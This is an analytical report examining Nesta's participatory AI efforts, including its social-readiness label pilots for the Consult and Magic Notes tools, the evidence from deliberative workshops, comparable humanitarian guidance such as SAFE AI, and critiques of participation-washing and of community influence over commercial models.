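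Nesta presents these results beside the figures for Magic Notes in its press release, and claims that its process can help overcome people's initial unease. But the poll respondents and workshop participants were different people answering different questions. "AI in social care" could mean software that decides who gets help, while Magic Notes writes up meetings. Participants rated Magic Notes only after discussing it, so nobody knows what they would have said about it beforehand. Deliberation may explain some of the gap between 29 and 83 per cent, but some of it must come from asking about a much more modest use of AI.

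The figures have also been reported inconsistently. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) attributed the finding that 86 per cent expected Magic Notes to improve services to "a separate survey", but Nesta's report gives it as a workshop result. Nesta has also published two figures for trust from the poll. Its article puts the share who agree that public bodies will use AI responsibly at 23 per cent, while its press release puts the share who trust them to do so at 40 per cent, and neither explains the difference.

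The poll results more firmly support the participants who complained about timing. In social care, 77 per cent of respondents thought it important or essential to consult the public before a tool is rolled out. For AI in the public sector generally, 27 per cent wanted consultation during testing and 28 per cent wanted it after a trial but before full rollout. Magic Notes was formally still in its pilot stage, but the pilot covered more than 100 councils, so it was hard to distinguish from a rollout.

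### Did deliberation change people's minds?

The share of participants who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 34 per cent at the start of the Consult workshops to 45 per cent by the end. This is a rise of 11 percentage points, or about a third, though Nesta calls it an 11 per cent increase. In the Magic Notes workshops, trust rose from 46 to 58 per cent among the public and care users combined. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*, a directory entry, describes the Consult change as statistically significant, which means it is unlikely to be due to chance but doesn't show what caused it.

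Nesta had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without attending. Some people give a different answer the second time because they have already thought about the question. Without a control group, Nesta cannot tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Researchers in Norway used one. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, held deliberative polls on using AI to settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and to decide on parole. They measured support on a scale from 1 to 7, and calculated the effect by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change:

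effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Arnesen and colleagues' supplementary tables show that average support for using AI in settling refugees rose from 4.28 to 5.22 among 118 participants and from 4.19 to 4.26 among 89 controls, a difference of about 0.9 of a point. Across the three uses, their statistical model put the effect at between 0.85 and 1 point, and the control group barely moved. This makes it more believable that Nesta's participants really changed their minds. It can't confirm the size of the change, because the Norwegian study measured support for particular uses and Nesta asked about trust in public bodies.

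Even a control group would not have shown which part of the day mattered, because participants in both countries received information, talked to one another and knew that somebody wanted their opinion. One person at the Consult workshops said it gave them "a bit of confidence that the Government is asking the public". If trust rises because people are asked, a label on a website may do little for those who were not in the workshops. Nesta could test this by showing the finished label to people who had not taken part.

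Adding a control group is practical. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls.

### Who took part, and who checked the script

The Consult group did not match the UK population by region, although Nesta describes it as broadly reflective of that population. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report For the AI tool ‘Consult’* (2025) reports that 25 per cent of participants came from the North East of England, which has about 4 per cent of the UK population. Another 21 per cent came from London and 19 per cent from the North West. The in-person workshops were held in these three regions, which probably explains the pattern. Only 3 per cent of participants came from the South East, the most populous region.

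The regional skew is unlikely to have changed the overall result much. If people in the North East were 20 percentage points keener on Consult than everyone else, giving them a quarter of the places would raise overall support by about four points, so the 60 per cent result would still hold. The skew would matter more for a tool whose effects differ by region, or for anyone who wanted to know what people think in Wales or Northern Ireland. Consult had only a handful of participants from there, and the Magic Notes table lists none. Sample size is a bigger limitation. Even a random sample of 144 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and a recruitment agency found these participants, who were willing to give up half a day for £70 or £90. Nesta acknowledged that the Magic Notes group began with unusually high trust in the public sector.

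The developer's role in the process is a more serious concern. Nesta calls its work independent social assurance, and it is independent in some respects. Nesta ran the sessions, registered its methods in advance, and paid for the project with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. But the developer supplies the evidence and reviews the scripts from which participants learn nearly everything they know about the tool. Beam and i.AI also each have someone on the project's advisory group.

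A developer should correct factual mistakes, because few others know how the tool works, but its opinion on whether the script is balanced deserves less trust. The reviewers Nesta names include no critic of the tool and no group of service users who could argue for a harsher script. The information on Magic Notes came mainly from surveys and interviews with pilot users about their own experience, and from tests by Beam's engineers. Participants then gave great weight to one pilot result, that 93 per cent of social workers valued the tool and wanted to keep it. That was reasonable given the evidence they had, but nobody outside Beam had measured how often the summaries were wrong. Nesta could address much of this by publishing the changes developers ask for and inviting a sceptic to review the script.

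Both developers also volunteered, and both tools leave decisions to people. The pilots can't show how the process would work for a tool the public might reject, such as one used in policing, where the poll found 38 per cent opposed to AI and 28 per cent in favour.

### Which level of participation does the label reach?

The label best fits consultation, the lowest of the four levels of participation defined in Nesta's 2021 briefing. Nesta's reports on the pilots don't place it on that scale, so this is an inference from the process, in which participants attend once, development doesn't depend on any task they do, and nobody has to follow their advice. The Red Cross trials gave people more say over how a tool was made.

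The label addresses whether anyone should use the tool at all, a question those trials hardly touched. It also requires the developer to respond publicly, which makes it stronger than a consultation whose results are ignored. But the briefing's own test was whether participation can change the outcome. With Magic Notes, participants could still influence training and safeguards, but they had little chance of influencing the decision to try the tool, which more than 100 councils had already made. The same workshops would have much more influence if a council agreed beforehand to wait for the result and said what result would stop it from going ahead.

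### Has anyone adopted it?

In December 2025 Nesta said it was working on assessments of other public sector tools over the coming months. Its project page, updated since the pilots ended, still lists only Consult and Magic Notes and describes the work as a proof of concept. The page mentions no department, council or regulator that requires the label. Nesta's centre has also used its methods elsewhere, including in a project for the Electoral Commission on the rules for funding political parties.

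Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), published this month, suggests why government demand may be slow to appear. Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and participation practitioners with experience of central government. Most described a culture in which officials feared opening their work to the public and the media, and they said engagement needed senior support and a proper budget. The study was small and focused on education and justice, but the fear of scrutiny it describes resembles the caution of the humanitarian agencies that liked the idea of a safety label but waited for somebody else to go first. Townend also recommends independent evaluations of which engagement methods work best, and so far the main evidence for Nesta's process comes from Nesta itself.

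## Who has taken up Nesta's ideas, and what do critics of participation say?

Nesta's clearest influence has been on British research, through its 2020 report on collective intelligence rather than its 2021 briefing. In the report, Nesta urged policymakers to put collective intelligence at the centre of British AI policy and predicted that the first major funder to spend £10 million on the field would have a lasting effect. *Artificial intelligence for collective intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a research strategy as a response to that report. The strategy belongs to a national research hub of seven universities, one of nine AI hubs that share about £100 million of government funding, an average of £11 million each. Bullock and colleagues attribute the spending to growing recognition of what AI could do, so Nesta can take some credit for the hub's subject but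 little for its funding.

The hub's researchers want to gather data from many people and devices, find patterns in them and use software to help people act on the results. For example, they might combine mobile phone traces with surveys to plan a city's transport. This follows the larger part of Nesta's report, on how AI can help groups, but it isn't participatory AI, because someone whose phone location is used to plan transport has had no say in the model. Abeba Birhane and six co-authors argue in *Power to the People?* that people can't participate without knowing it.

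The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the 2021 framework in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Its *Participatory AI Framework* page summarises the four levels and the Red Cross prototypes. The OECD doesn't vet or endorse the tools it lists, and nobody has submitted a use case for this one. The listing makes the framework easier to find, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it outside Nesta's own project.

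Academic authors have cited the briefing for different purposes. Birhane and her co-authors mention it in a single clause, as an example of participation that aims at humanitarian benefits. Fernando Delgado and three colleagues discuss it more fully in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They call Nesta's four levels and three similar classifications "valuable starting points", then build their own scale, from consulting people to letting them own the process. People who own the process decide how participation will work as well as its outcomes, which fills a gap that Nesta had admitted in its levels.

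*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) cites the briefing and draws on interviews with several practitioners, including Berditchevskaia and Aaron Halfaker of the ORES project. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the briefing for "Project Dorian", one of its nine examples of participatory AI, and credits the project with speeding up resource allocation. This is presumably the Hurricane Dorian exercise, in which volunteers corrected a classifier's labels, which is not the same as delivering aid faster.

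### SAFE AI: parallel work

SAFE AI is the humanitarian guidance that most resembles Nesta's. CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funded both SAFE AI and Nesta's briefing. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI into three tiers of risk. If a tool directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information, the agency must design it with the community. The framework isn't binding, so this requirement applies only to agencies that choose to follow it. Independent audits are still being planned. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page lists the current version as 1.2, from August 2026.

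The evidence suggests that Nesta and SAFE AI have been in contact, but not that SAFE AI borrowed Nesta's ideas. Both divide a project into four stages and ask why people are taking part, who is missing and how to reward participants. Berditchevskaia joined SAFE AI's leaders on the panel recorded in CDAC Network's *Building trust in digital humanitarian action* (2025), and CDAC Network's *Community of Practice* page lists an online course on community crisis intelligence by Nesta, CDAC and two other bodies. But in their history of SAFE AI, McElhinney and colleagues mention Nesta only as a partner in conference sessions. They credit a 2024 keynote by Birhane with setting their approach to power and accountability, and the long list of experts they thank includes nobody from Nesta.

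In December 2024, SAFE AI's team and FilmAid Kenya also held focus groups with 193 people in Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* describes this as the first documented effort to engage refugee communities in AI design and governance. Nesta was working on much the same problem, and had held its workshops with residents of Antakya a month earlier.

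### Unpaid work and manufactured consent

Some of the sharpest criticism of participatory AI predates Nesta's briefing. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe that AI already depends on a lot of participation, much of it unpaid or unacknowledged. Online workers labelled the photographs in ImageNet, a foundational dataset for modern image recognition. Web users label more pictures for free whenever they pass a test to prove they are human. If this counts as participation, Nesta's contribution level could describe ordinary data labour. Sloane and colleagues want developers to treat such participation as work by asking for consent, offering an alternative and paying people.

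They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses participants to make its plans look legitimate. In their example from city planning, cities began to require workshops before approving a project, and the workshops could become performances whose results the experts ignored. A government that made Nesta's label compulsory would run the same risk.

Nesta accepted much of this criticism from the start. Mona Sloane advised on the briefing and reviewed it, and its design questions cover both rewards and the intent behind participation. Nesta also paid participants in its UK pilots at least £20 an hour. Pay addresses the complaint about free labour but not the one about consent, because an organisation can pay people well and then ignore them. Organisations can protect participants better by saying publicly, before the first meeting, which decisions are still open. In *SAFE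 AI Tools and Guidance*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) ask agencies to do this and to admit which decisions they have no authority to share.

### Participation that leaves power where it was

Birhane and her co-authors take up Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that if those in charge keep their power, participation lets them claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit. *Power to the People?* traces the problem to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when administrators worked through local chiefs, which gave their own authority an appearance of consent.

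Two language projects show why it matters who controls the data. Masakhane, which Nesta cites as a model for data collection, brought together more than 400 people from over 20 countries. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Participants had a lot of power inside the project, but they shared their data, so companies with more computing power could build products from the results and keep the profits. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to let companies have the recordings. They insisted that any technology built from the data should be made by Māori and benefit them directly.

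The important difference is who controlled the data afterwards, which the four levels don't capture. Nesta's question about closing a project covers this, at least in principle, but the Red Cross trials ended with data ownership still unsettled.

Birhane and her co-authors want more participation, but with clearer limits, one of which is that it can't replace democratic government. Citizens have a right to hold officials to account, and a panel convened by a private body has no comparable authority. A favourable label from Nesta therefore can't authorise a council to use a tool, although it can inform the councillors who decide. *Power to the People?* also argues against judging participation by narrow criteria, because benefits such as confidence and shared knowledge come slowly and are hard to measure. That is plausible, but it means a funder can't tell whether a benefit is slow to appear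 or absent.

### Most projects only consult

To find out how much say participants usually get, Delgado and his colleagues examined 80 research papers that described participatory work on AI systems and interviewed 12 of the authors. Their counts in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* are stark:

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
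| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They looked for accounts of designing an AI system, which a project would seldom produce if its participants rejected AI at the first meeting. The other figures are harder to attribute to the choice of papers. Nesta's trial in Nepal compares well with them, because residents and staff there did influence the model.

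Many project teams used substitutes for the people affected. Teachers played the part of children, and actors played patients. Other teams trained models of participants' preferences, as WeBuildAI did for food donations. Delgado and his colleagues warn that such models become outdated, because they keep applying preferences that participants may no longer hold. One researcher they interviewed had asked people to choose between pairs of options for allocating resources, and found that many had changed their priorities by the end of the exercise. Some had at first thought only of their own access to resources, then begun to wonder whether poverty should count.

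Practitioners defend modest participation on practical grounds. One told the researchers that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces more meaningful participation. They insist that project leaders decide in advance how much authority participants will have, but not that every project hand over ownership. This position seems right. An afternoon may be enough to judge a tool that drafts notes, as long as nobody describes the session as shared control.

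Work from the past two years suggests that the pattern persists in aid. McElhinney and colleagues report that consultation happens in the sector but genuine co-design is very rare. People in Kakuma told them that agencies had sometimes ignored their views. SAFE AI responds by raising the problem with a community before mentioning AI, and by treating a decision not to use AI as a legitimate result. Nesta's label also lets people oppose a tool, but only after someone has built it.

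### What can a community decide about a commercial model?

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), by Harini Suresh and colleagues, raises a problem for any framework that assumes AI is developed locally, because people in one place may have no influence over a general-purpose model built for use everywhere. Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on chosen examples, gives them only some influence. Bondre, citing Suresh and colleagues, notes that a fine-tuned model can inherit the original's biases. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* extends the point to institutions, arguing that local workshops and data collection are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, the supplier and the acceptable level of risk.

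Suppose an aid agency wants to buy a chatbot, built on a commercial language model, that tells displaced people where and when to collect food. The chatbot would fall in SAFE AI's highest risk tier because it directly affects people's access to aid. Applying SAFE AI's design steps and contract terms to this case gives roughly this division.

| Decision | How far is it open to the community? |
|---|---|
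| Whether to use a chatbot at all, and for which questions | Fully, if the agency asks before choosing a supplier |
| What the chatbot must never do, such as collect children's details | Largely, but the agency has to test that it obeys |
| How people complain or reach a human being | Fully, within the agency's budget |
| When to pause or withdraw it | Fully, if the agency has agreed to share this power |
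| Whether to accept a new version of the model | Only if the contract requires notice and lets the agency delay the update |
| Who may inspect the system's records | Only if the contract gives the agency or an auditor that right |
| What data the original model learned from, and how well it knows the local language | Not at all |

The last row can undermine the others. Companies train most commercial models mainly on English and a few other widely used languages. According to ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable* (2025), a summary of a Foreign Office meeting, 90 per cent of the training data for language AI is in 17 languages. A model that works poorly in a language may leave out a "not" and send families to a distribution point on a day when it is closed. Local speakers are the most likely to catch such an error, but they can't retrain the model. McElhinney and colleagues advise the agency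 to change the system's design or refuse to use it, because adding translation won't fix a model that doesn't work in the language.

The agency could instead run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It would then control when the model changed, but the community still could not influence the original training. The agency would also need technical staff, which the Cameroon Red Cross, for example, lacked.

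Several rows of the table depend on the contract, so the timing of participation matters. An agency has most leverage before it signs, and a community consulted afterwards may ask for audits or delays that the agency can no longer obtain. A large supplier may refuse such terms even before signing. McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to treat refusal of the basic terms as a reason not to buy, and suggest that agencies work together to put pressure on dominant suppliers.

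Nesta has responded to this objection by moving from designing tools to judging finished ones. This approach has limits. In the Consult pilot, participants could object to the government's reliance on an American company's model but could not change it. A community's strongest power over a commercial model is therefore to refuse it, and the value of refusing depends on having an alternative. If the agency has already closed its telephone helpline to save money, people who reject the chatbot may get no information.

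### Who pays for participation?

Speakers at the Foreign Office meeting in March 2025 said that participatory AI takes time and money, and that humanitarian AI was getting too little of either. The department's humanitarian director told attendees that 300 million people needed lifesaving support and that, after funding cuts, the system would reach only 100 million. A series of workshops is difficult to defend when so many people would go without that support. According to McElhinney and colleagues, agencies adopted AI faster as their budgets shrank, partly to save money.

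SAFE AI tries to keep costs down by using the complaint and feedback systems that agencies already run, and by asking less of low-risk projects. It says a medium-risk tool typically takes one to two weeks to go through the process. That timeline is hard to reconcile with its guidance that one-off consultation isn't co-design. The fieldwork in Kakuma was possible only because FilmAid Kenya had spent years building relationships in the camp.

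Some researchers argue that participation pays for itself. *Participatory AI* (2025), a set of case studies in the Scandinavian tradition, concludes that early involvement saves money by preventing rework and resistance. In one project, Wikinsert, participants rejected automation, so the team avoided building features nobody wanted. Case studies can't show what the same projects would have cost without participation, but it is plausible that early involvement saves money in this way.

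However, the savings may not go to whoever paid for the workshops. Sloane and colleagues write that a company may find it worthwhile to involve people early on, but it then expects to sell the product in new places without paying for participation again, even though the people there have had no say.

Grants and aid budgets have so far covered much of the cost for both Nesta and SAFE AI. McElhinney and colleagues now want donors to make their framework a condition of funding and to pay for independent audits. In their practical guidance, they tell agencies to budget from the outset for participants' time, translation and facilitation, and call reliance on unpaid community labour "participation washing in another form". If donors impose the condition without funding it, the cost will fall hardest on local organisations, which often hold the most detailed data about their communities and have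 the least capacity to govern AI.
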